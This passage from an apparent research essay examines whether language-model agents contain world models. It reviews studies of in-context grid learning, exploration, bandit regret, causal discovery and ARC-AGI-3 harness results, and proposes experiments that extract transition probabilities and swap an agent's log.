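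Their other evidence is weaker. Replacing a late-layer activation from a ring context with one from a grid context almost completely transferred the preference for the grid, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring context. But the replacement activation was recorded while the model processed a walk on the grid, and late in the network the activation at the final position already contains most of the prediction, so the replacement may have transferred the prediction rather than a model of the grid. The model also needed more context to learn the grid than the ring, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret as a preference for simpler structures. A model that copied imperfectly could also need more context for the grid, because the grid has 48 possible steps to learn and the ring has 32. They conclude that the model copies from the context and infers its structure at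 the same time.

The difference between copying and inference matters less for the theorems than it might seem, because a long enough log of transitions already counts as a world model, and induction is a way of reading one. According to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), induction heads can learn to match longer chains of preceding words, which lets them predict different successors for the same word in different contexts. An agent would need something similar to predict that "right" works on a normal day and fails on a crossed one.

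But Park's task is too easy to reveal a complete world model. A predictor that had learned only one neighbour for each word could score 100%, because the score is the total probability assigned to valid next words. As with the myopic agents in the many-goals theorem, success at a goal that depends only on the next step leaves most of the transition probabilities undetermined. The language model also takes no actions that affect the walk, so the task can't show whether it can predict the effects of different actions.

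### Using the grid for another task

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could use the grid for anything other than continuing the walk. They call a representation *inert* in a given context if it exists in the activations but does not causally affect the response. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

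The models predicted valid next words when the walk formed the start of their own reply, but they did much worse when the same kind of walk appeared in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. The geometry in the activations was about equally good in both cases, so a poorer representation can't explain the difference.

The researchers then devised a task called adaptive world modelling. After a walk, the model saw up to ten examples of a rule that linked words by their positions, such as "two cells down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The positions never appeared in the prompt, so the model had to work them out from the walk. The best open models got only about 40% right on the four-by-four grid. Guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33% on a one-cell rule.

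When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75%, so they could often learn the rule from examples. Their main difficulty was using the positions implied by the walk. The words' activations also reflected the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk.

Lepori and colleagues repeated the task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which can all write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They did better than the open models, especially on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when given the coordinates. Most of the four could also predict valid next words on grids, so a general inability to learn from the walk does not explain the failure on the new task. Lepori and colleagues did not test later models, which may do better.

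These results resemble a goal-switch test in which the model achieves the familiar goal and fails the new one. They don't show that the model lacks the transition information. A long walk contains nearly every pair of neighbours, which is enough to work out which words are two cells apart in a straight line, because two such words share one neighbour while two words that touch diagonally share two. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually identified a grid of the right size, although the grading was lenient. The models may have had the information but been unable to carry out the extra steps. Whether or not they had it, a model that answers 40% of these questions correctly has a failure rate of about 0.6, because an agent that knew the grid and the rule could answer them all.

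### Exploring before the goal is known

In Lepori's experiments, the researchers supplied the evidence. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, had agents gather it themselves. They built 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and versions of simple games. An agent could click on cells, move, wait or reset the world for as long as it liked, with no reward. It knew what type of test would follow, but not the particular question. It then had to do one of three things:

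- choose the missing part of a final image from six options;
- detect when one of the world's rules had changed;
- reach a target arrangement of part of the grid.

The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B, and each attempted every problem once. The human baseline outscored all of them on every type of test. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, however, because the baseline is the 80th-percentile score among 20 attempts at each problem, which favors the humans. On a test scored as right or wrong, five successes out of 20 are enough to give the baseline full marks.

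The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, while the two together made up no more than 7% of any model's. Claude never used a reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, which is a good way to check whether the same actions have the same effects. The models did this far less. Warrier and colleagues also report that models often kept to the rules they had inferred while exploring, even after recognising that the test contradicted those rules.

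In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), different models explored three environments without a task, and a fixed agent based on Qwen3-4B then attempted tasks using the results of that exploration. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the checkpoints used to measure coverage, and its exploration raised the fixed agent's success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Qwen3-4B reached only 28.5% when it explored, and reinforcement learning on tasks lowered this to 18.8%. Ineffective exploration could make later performance worse than no exploration.

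This experiment shows that useful information about an environment can be outside an agent's weights, since only the explorer changed and the acting agent stayed the same. It also shows that models vary greatly in their ability to explore, so results for a small open model are weak evidence about the strongest models.

### Regret in bandit tasks

Bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between slot-machine arms, come closest to the theorems' measure of performance. As *DORA Explorer* (2026) defines it, total regret over T choices is

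R<sub>T</sub> = Tμ\* − E[Σ<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub>],

where μ\* is the average payout of the best arm and μ<sub>a<sub>t</sub></sub> is that of the arm chosen at step t. The comparison is with the informed optimum, and the regret includes the cost of exploring.

An agent can fail badly here by deciding too soon. Suppose one arm gives a point 60% of the time and the other 40%. An agent that tries each arm once, then always uses the one that gave a point (tossing a coin if the results were the same), settles on the worse arm 40% of the time. Its average regret is 0.08 per choice however long the task lasts. An agent that keeps checking the other arm, but less and less often, can bring this average down to zero. Its total regret is then *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than T.

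Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, tested whether pretrained language models explore by putting the description of a bandit and the history of choices in the prompt. *EVOLvE* (2024) fitted curves to models' regret and found that it grew linearly under almost every method for Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters. The largest models came close to sublinear regret when given suitable support at test time, such as guidance from a bandit algorithm. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared models including GPT-4 with standard bandit algorithms and found that the models often committed early to an inferior arm unless prompted to explore.

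More recent models showed a similar rigidity. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. With the least random settings, when one arm was clearly better, all three chose it at least 95% of the time. When the arms were equally good, the models tended to turn a slight preference based on an arm's position into a persistent choice. This does no harm while the arms are equal, but an agent that rarely re-checks would be slow to notice if one of them became worse.

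Training can reduce regret without fixing this. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on bandits achieved regret comparable to that of standard algorithms, but some could give up on an arm too early after a few poor results. As with meta-training, average regret can be low even when regret is high in particular environments. Another approach is to build an exploration strategy into the agent. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Arumugam and Griffiths in which a language model carried out a version of Thompson sampling. This could work much better than relying on the prompt alone to produce exploration.

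A model's stated plans cannot reliably replace these measurements. In biochemical search tasks, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they stated an intention to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare their choices were. The correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

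Even perfect results on bandits would reveal little about a world model. A bandit has a single state, and its agent has a single goal. To choose well, the agent needs to know which arm is best, but not how much reward any arm gives. If five arms are equally likely to be best, identifying the best one takes only about 2.3 bits of information.

### Experiments on hidden causes

Causal discovery is a more demanding test of evidence-gathering. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents which variables in a set directly affected an outcome, and by how much. The variables had meaningless names, so agents couldn't rely on facts learned in training, such as that smoking causes cancer. Agents had a budget for observations and experiments, and experiments used more of it.

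An agent testing whether X directly affects an outcome Y can easily design an experiment that doesn't answer the question. Suppose X affects Y only through a third variable, Z. Changing X will still change Y. To learn that X has no direct effect, the agent has to hold Z fixed while it changes X, just as the investigator in the causal-model theorem forces the other variables to fixed values.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 used such experiments well when someone else had run them. It identified exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 cases when given data in which each candidate varied while the others stayed fixed, but in only nine of the same 15 when the others were free to change. In a separate test, it received the true causal graph and only had to estimate the effect sizes, but it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

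Across 13 models from five companies, the benchmark attributes 94.5% of errors to the design of experiments and the rest to inference. This figure probably makes the models' inference look better than it is, because the scoring assigns each error to the earliest stage that went wrong, and an agent that never tests a variable cannot misread the result. The comparison between 14 and nine is more direct evidence, though it comes from one model and a small sample.

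More data partly made up for poor experimental design. Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, even though agents with the largest budget ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes. Three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so when given a five-step written procedure, but they still did worse than stronger models.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compared language models with a classical algorithm on a similar problem. It scored each method on how well it recovered the arrows in a causal graph, with 100% for a perfect graph. The classical method scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for randomly generated graphs. The language models tended to claim too many arrows. Deb and colleagues describe their results as an audit of the benchmark.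 They plan to recalibrate it because random graphs score so well, so the exact ranking may change.

In both benchmarks, the agent changes the environment and reports a causal model itself, whereas in the causal-model theorem, an investigator changes the environment and infers a causal model from the agent's decisions. An agent might make good decisions after every shift and still report a poor causal model, or report the right one and decide badly.

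### How close the tests come to the theorems' premises

None of the studies fixes one history and then compares the agent's performance on many goals with the best performance possible for an agent that knows the environment. Showing that the adapted agent contains a world model would require that comparison.

| Study | Environments and goals | Compared with the informed optimum? | Several goals after one fixed history? |
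|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Grids, rings and lattices; one goal | In effect, since knowing the graph gives 100% | No |
| Lepori and colleagues | Four graphs, each with 1,000 arrangements of words; next-word prediction and up to three rules | In effect, since knowing the graph and rule gives 100% | Nearly: the same kind of walk precedes each task |
| Warrier and colleagues | 43 worlds; three types of test | Only roughly, because chance may prevent a perfect score | No: the agent explores afresh for each test |
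| Bandit studies | Many sets of payouts; one goal | Yes, including the cost of exploring | No |
| Liu, Peng and colleagues | Hundreds of causal graphs; one goal | No: the benchmark scores the reported causes and effects | No |

Even the studies with many environments mostly report averages, while the theorems assume a bound that holds for every environment or goal in the set. A good average would still be useful evidence. In the tests by Richens and colleagues, extraction worked even though their agents failed at some goals. But a model's score on one goal after each history can't show whether the model could have achieved other goals after the same history.

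### Applying the extraction algorithm to a language model

Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues present extraction as the remaining case, which finds the world model from a policy and its goals. An experiment could apply extraction to an in-context learner by querying copies of a saved context, since the queries must all start from the same history.

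The environment could be five rooms in a ring, named after unrelated words, each with a red lever and a blue lever. Pulling a lever moves the agent clockwise with some probability and anticlockwise otherwise. The designer draws a separate probability for each of the ten levers, so pretraining can't supply them. The agent always sees which room it is in, can reach every room, and faces the same probabilities throughout, as the many-goals theorem assumes. The experiment would then go as follows:

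1. Put a log of 200 random pulls in the model's context, which gives about 20 records for each lever.
2. Give each copy of this context a bet about one lever. For example, the copy should pull red now to bet that at most k of 100 later pulls of that lever will go clockwise, or blue to bet that more than k will. Only the copy's first pull matters, so a script can make the 100 later ones.
3. Estimate each lever's probability from the threshold at which most copies switch bets, as in the original algorithm.

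Swapping the roles of red and blue in half of the repeated queries would cancel any preference for one colour or position, like the one in the bandit study. Testing the ten levers at seven thresholds each, with 20 repeats per threshold, would require 1,400 first moves per log.

The investigator knows the true probabilities, so they can calculate each bet's chance of success without running the script. They can then check whether the model's failure rate relative to the informed optimum stays below ½, as Cifuentes's version of the theorem requires. They should also compare the model's estimates with the log, because if a lever goes clockwise 90% of the time, the share of clockwise results in 20 pulls will typically be off by about 0.07. An estimate that matches the log but not the true probability would show that the model had used its evidence correctly.

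Several variations would help show where the information in the estimates comes from. With an empty log, the estimates should be unrelated to the true probabilities. Reversing every recorded outcome for one lever should reverse the estimate for that lever and leave the others unchanged. Leaving one room out of the log would test whether the model fills the gap with a pattern from the other rooms. Writing the ten probabilities in the prompt would serve the same purpose as Lepori's coordinates, by showing whether the model understands the bets at all.

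The log could also come from the model's own exploration, done before it is told which bets will follow. If the extracted probabilities were accurate with the supplied log but poor with the model's own, the model would be weak at gathering evidence. If they were poor with both logs, but the model did well when the prompt stated the probabilities, it would be weak at using evidence. Asking the model for its estimates would be quicker, but what a model writes can differ from what it does, as the biochemical study illustrates.

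A brief, non-exhaustive search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that applied the extraction algorithm to a language model, but researchers do cite the theorem in work on language-model agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that general agents need world models, then trains a language model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. This produces a world model by training for prediction, but doesn't test whether an agent trained to act already had one.

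The experiment might well succeed with models that fail Lepori's task. Each bet concerns one lever, so a model can place the bet by counting the relevant records and comparing the share with the threshold. It never has to combine two steps of the environment, as it must in Lepori's task to find the word two cells down.

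## When notes, retrieval and tools do the adapting, which system do the theorems describe?

The proposed experiment with the ring of rooms puts the whole log of lever pulls in the model's context. Many real agents collect more evidence than the context can hold, so the scaffold keeps it in a file and the model fetches what it needs. Suppose the file records 1,000 pulls of each of the ten levers, and the model can search it and run short programs on it. When a bet arrives, the context holds the records for only one lever. "The agent" could then mean any of three systems.

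| Candidate agent | What it includes | Failure rate on bets about ten later pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | The model with an empty context and no tools | 0.5 for all ten levers |
| Weights with current context | Also the text in front of the model when the bet arrives | 0.12 for one lever, 0.5 for the other nine |
| Whole system | Also the file, the search tools and the programs | 0.12 for all ten levers |

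The 0.5 comes from tossing a coin. The 0.12 is the voting learner's upper limit with 1,000 records of a lever, averaged over the logs it might have collected. A bound of δ = 0.2 therefore holds for the whole system but not for the weights alone.

In the whole system, the scaffold turns the history h into a store W(h). For a goal ψ, it or the model fetches a context R(W(h), ψ), and the weights choose an action from that context:

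π(a | h; ψ) = π<sub>θ</sub>(a | R(W(h), ψ)).

The whole system follows a fixed rule from histories to actions, so it counts as a policy in the many-goals theorem. The theorem's conclusion therefore applies to the whole system, not to the weights alone. An investigator can recover all ten probabilities by querying the whole system, but would learn nothing about this ring by querying only the weights.

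### One set of weights in two harnesses

The largest public comparison of this kind comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games played on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It receives no instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 private games for a competition.

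The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If people who completed a level on first contact typically needed h actions and the agent needs a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² on that level, up to 115%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A game's score averages its level scores, giving later levels more weight, and can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over games. Exploratory moves in the game count as actions, but reasoning and tool calls do not.

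In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses (scaffolds). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

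| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two scores that ARC Prize highlights, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and the Provider Adapter run also cost about a third less. An EconoTimes article of 28 October 2026 still gave the two highlighted scores.

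The Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that its handling of the conversation matters a great deal on its own. ARC Prize did not report separate results for each feature, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for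 Astra show an even larger difference in percentage points.

In the Astra results, a lower bound of 90% on every game's score also holds for one system and fails for another with the same weights. The first system averaged 99.9% over 55 games. No game can score above 100%, so the shortfalls add up to about 5.5 percentage points, and every game must have scored above 90% even allowing for rounding. The Standard harness averaged 54.8% at the same reasoning effort, so at least one game must have scored below 90%.

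### Why the score is not a regret bound

Every game scored above 90%, but the score compares the agent with people who also had to explore, so it doesn't bound regret against an optimal player who already knows the game. If a typical newcomer needs 40 actions to finish a level and an informed player needs ten, an agent that takes 40 scores 100% despite a regret of 30 actions against the informed optimum. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it learns efficiently, but it doesn't show how close Astra came to an informed player's performance.

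The games also differ from the sets of shifts and goals that the theorems use. The causal-model theorem requires many interventions on the variables of one environment, chosen so that every arrow in the causal graph affects some decision, while ARC-AGI-3 has separate games with different rules. The many-goals theorem requires bets about every transition, but each level has one way to win, and a player can finish it without learning what an irrelevant object does. Players also can't return to a completed level, which violates the condition that every state be reachable from every other.

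A score on 55 games doesn't bound regret on other games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, it improved on its predecessor by much less, and it scored below its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Witness's creator thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though the benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

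### Documents that supply the label

Retrieval can turn an unlabelled shift into a labelled one. Suppose a coding agent learns from a release note that version 3 of a library reverses the order of two arguments. The note is a domain label, but the system still has to work out how the change affects each call. If the agent instead finds a complete manual for version 3, the manual contains much of the world model, and the weights mainly need to encode how to follow it. In the theorem's notation, the function π(d | pa<sub>D</sub>, σ) then includes the whole collection of manuals, and the version number σ selects one.

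An agent often can't tell in advance which documents it needs. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, October 2026) studies this problem in agents that work in shared databases and offices. Its system simulates several sequences of actions before carrying one out. To predict the result of each simulated step, such as deleting a file, a language model queries the real environment up to six times through read-only tools and can run Python on what it finds.

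They prove that choosing the reads one at a time can be exponentially more efficient. Suppose the answer is a string of β random bits in a single record, and D lookups lead to it. Each lookup reveals which of K possible records comes next. For example, a customer's record might name an account, the account a policy, and the policy an exception. The proof compares two ways of reading:

1. An adaptive reader follows the chain and has the answer after at most D + 1 reads.
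2. A non-adaptive reader has to choose all M records before seeing any of them. There are K<sup>D</sup> equally likely places for the answer, so its choice includes the right one with probability at most M/K<sup>D</sup>.
3. Its reads therefore supply on average at most βM/K<sup>D</sup> bits about the answer. Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum error rate, implies that it is wrong with probability at least 1 − M/K<sup>D</sup> − 1/β.
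4. To be wrong with probability at most ε, it needs at least (1 − ε − 1/β)K<sup>D</sup> reads.

With three lookups, ten options at each lookup, 100 bits and an error rate of 10%, the adaptive reader needs four reads and the non-adaptive reader needs at least 890. Li and colleagues describe this as a worst case. If the task reveals which records matter, the agent can request them all at once.

They also tested a non-adaptive version of their system with the same limit of six reads. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 53.9% to 38.0%. On the easiest, it fell only from 87.6% to 82.2%, as the theory would suggest. However, in seven of the eight groups of tasks, the drop was exactly the same number of tasks for GPT-5.4 and a small Qwen model. That would be very unlikely in independent runs, so the size of the effect needs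 replication.

Live reading changed prediction accuracy much more. In simulated office work, the Qwen model correctly predicted the environment's next response 82.2% of the time when it could query the environment, compared with 5.9% for a simulator working from a fixed description. In AppWorld, the figures were 41.1% and 6.9%.

This is close to Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model, but the environment supplies only part of what the prediction needs. An agent can check whether a file exists by reading the environment, but the rule that deleting a file removes it is in the weights or in a policy document. "The whole system" has to exclude the live environment, because an environment trivially contains all the information about itself, and including it would make the claim that the system contains a world model almost empty.

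### Logs and notes

A log contains evidence that the agent gathered itself. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without one. Its harness appends every observation, action and outcome to a text file, which the agent can analyse with code. The comparison agent had the same tools and could write its own notes, but had no log. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it.

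The log helped most in games where the current board doesn't reveal how the game works. In one such game, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well in games where the board largely shows what to do.

Fox and colleagues then cut the model's context limit from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The agent without a log got steadily worse, but the one with the log scored 44.3%, no worse than before. Its performance depended on the store outside its context, so anyone who examined only the context at a given moment would underestimate the information the system could use.

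The agent also needs a way to use the log:

| Tools available with the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading the file | 23.1% |
| Also text search | 27.2% |
| Also Python | 38.3% |
| Also writing and editing files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log did about as well as one with a full set of tools but no log. The log contained the same kind of evidence in every row, but most of the benefit appeared only when the agent could search and calculate.

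Notes can also carry information from one attempt to the next. In NetHack, a dungeon game where death ends the episode, Fox and colleagues gave each agent five episodes in a row and kept the log between them. Over five episodes, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without. The difference was modest in the first episode, when there were no earlier episodes to consult. With the log, the agent could use a fatal mistake as evidence in the next attempt, as in the version of ForkWorld where memory survives the trap. All five episodes used the same random seed, so part of the gain may come from remembering a particular dungeon.

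### World models written as programs

A world model is easiest to find when the agent writes it as a program. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes Python code for each game, including a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent replays its recorded actions through the program and compares the predicted boards with the real ones, cell by cell. It then uses the program to search for a plan. While it carries out the plan, another program stops it if the real board differs from the predicted one.

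An investigator could run such a program on any state and action without querying the agent's policy. But a program that agrees with the records can still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't visited, and its existence doesn't show that the agent relies on it.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested whether requiring the program helps. One version of the agent had to maintain only a written description of the game. Another also had to maintain a program, and a third also had to simplify the program regularly and check it against the records. The table gives scores on the public games.

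| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program required | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, while the version with simplification and checking scored highest in all four. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description completed all 183 public levels, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Each version played each game only once, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so some of the games may have been in their training data.

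The experiment doesn't show that agents can do without a world model. Every version could run code and kept its conversation, so an agent without a permanent program could still write short ones when it needed them. The agent in the study by Fox and colleagues wasn't told to build a model, but it wrote its own transition functions for the two-block maze and used them to find routes of more than 50 moves. On the public games it scored 82.1% with Claude Fable 5, counting the better of two runs. *Schema* (2026) describes a harness designed to learn environments as programs. Fox and colleagues put its comparable score at 84.4%, from a combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

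### Does the store belong to the agent?

The ARC Prize Foundation originally excluded harnesses from its official leaderboard. It compared the model to a person entering a testing centre with no knowledge of the games, and argued that future general systems shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. It also had evidence that such help may not transfer to other games. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one researchers built around a few of the games. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. A score with a handcrafted harness therefore partly reflects its designers' knowledge of the games.

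OpenAI replied that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation. It trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a test that discards that reasoning measures a setup its products don't use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly conceded the point. He would exclude harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accept general-purpose settings available to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results for both of its harnesses.

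That dispute is mainly about who deserves credit for a score. The argument for including the store is stronger when applying the theorems. The policy in the many-goals theorem takes the agent's history as an input, and a log that the agent collected is a record of that history. Excluding the log because it is outside the weights would mean excluding the context too, which would leave a learner with no evidence. If the scaffold moves a line of the log from the context to a file, and the model fetches it whenever it matters, the system's behaviour stays the same, so it would be odd to say that the system had lost part of its world model.

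The case for excluding the store from the system is stronger when someone else wrote it, as in the earlier experiment with a fixed acting agent and various explorers. The agent and store together might satisfy a regret bound, and the theorem would then apply to the combination, but the acting agent would not have learned the environment. The store also may not be distributed with the weights. Someone who downloads only the weights should leave the notes out, while a company that wants to know what an assistant can do in its database should include the notes the assistant has built up there.

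### Swapping the store

An experiment can test where an agent keeps information about a particular environment, wherever we draw the system's boundary. Fox and colleagues deleted the store, which shows that the agent needs it but not why. The agent may do worse because it has forgotten which moves it already tried, or because it spends its time writing replacement notes. A better test would also swap in a store of the same format and length from another environment. If the agent relies on the store for information about its environment, it should then act as if it were in the other one.

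In the ring-of-rooms example, the investigator could build two rings, A and B, that look identical but differ in each lever's probability. Copies of the system would collect a log in each ring. The investigator would then place fresh copies in ring A, change one component at a time, and extract the probabilities with the same bets as before.

| Where the information about ring A is | Delete the log | Swap in ring B's log | Clear the context |
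|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | No change | No change | No change |
| In the current context | No change | No change | The system guesses |
| In the log | The system guesses | It bets as if it were in ring B | No change |

A real system may fall between these rows, and the investigator can calculate where from the extracted probabilities. Suppose a lever goes clockwise 90% of the time in ring A and 20% of the time in ring B. If the investigator extracts 0.3 after the swap, the estimate has moved 0.6 of the possible 0.7, or 86% of the way from ring A's value to ring B's.

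Only the system's first pull after the swap should count, because later outcomes would contradict the log and a good learner would start to distrust it. The two environments must also look the same, so swapping logs between existing ARC-AGI-3 games would probably fail because the system could see that the boards didn't match. The test would need pairs of games with identical boards and different rules, such as two keys with their effects exchanged. As a control, the investigator should swap in a log that another copy of the system collected in ring A. If this changes the bets substantially, the system depends on something in its own notes besides the facts about the ring.

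The investigator should also ask some copies where each lever is likely to lead, and record these predictions as well as the actions. If the predictions follow ring B's log but the bets don't, the system can read the log but doesn't use it to decide. Similarly, some models had a grid in their activations that they couldn't use for a new task.

Other kinds of store allow more precise changes. If an agent relies on manuals, the investigator could replace the version 3 manual with version 2's and check which argument order the agent uses. For an agent like Rodionov's, the investigator could alter one rule in the program and leave the written description unchanged. If the agent's plans follow the altered rule, it relies on the program. If they follow the description, the program may be a by-product.

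Another useful test would be to keep the store and swap the weights. If several different models extract the same ten probabilities from one log, the facts about the ring must be in the log, and the models contribute a general ability to read and calculate. Notes that only their author can interpret would fail this test even if they contained all the facts. The reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for Astra is even harder to study, because ARC Prize can't see it. An outside investigator might be able to delete or swap all of it, but couldn't change one belief about a particular game.
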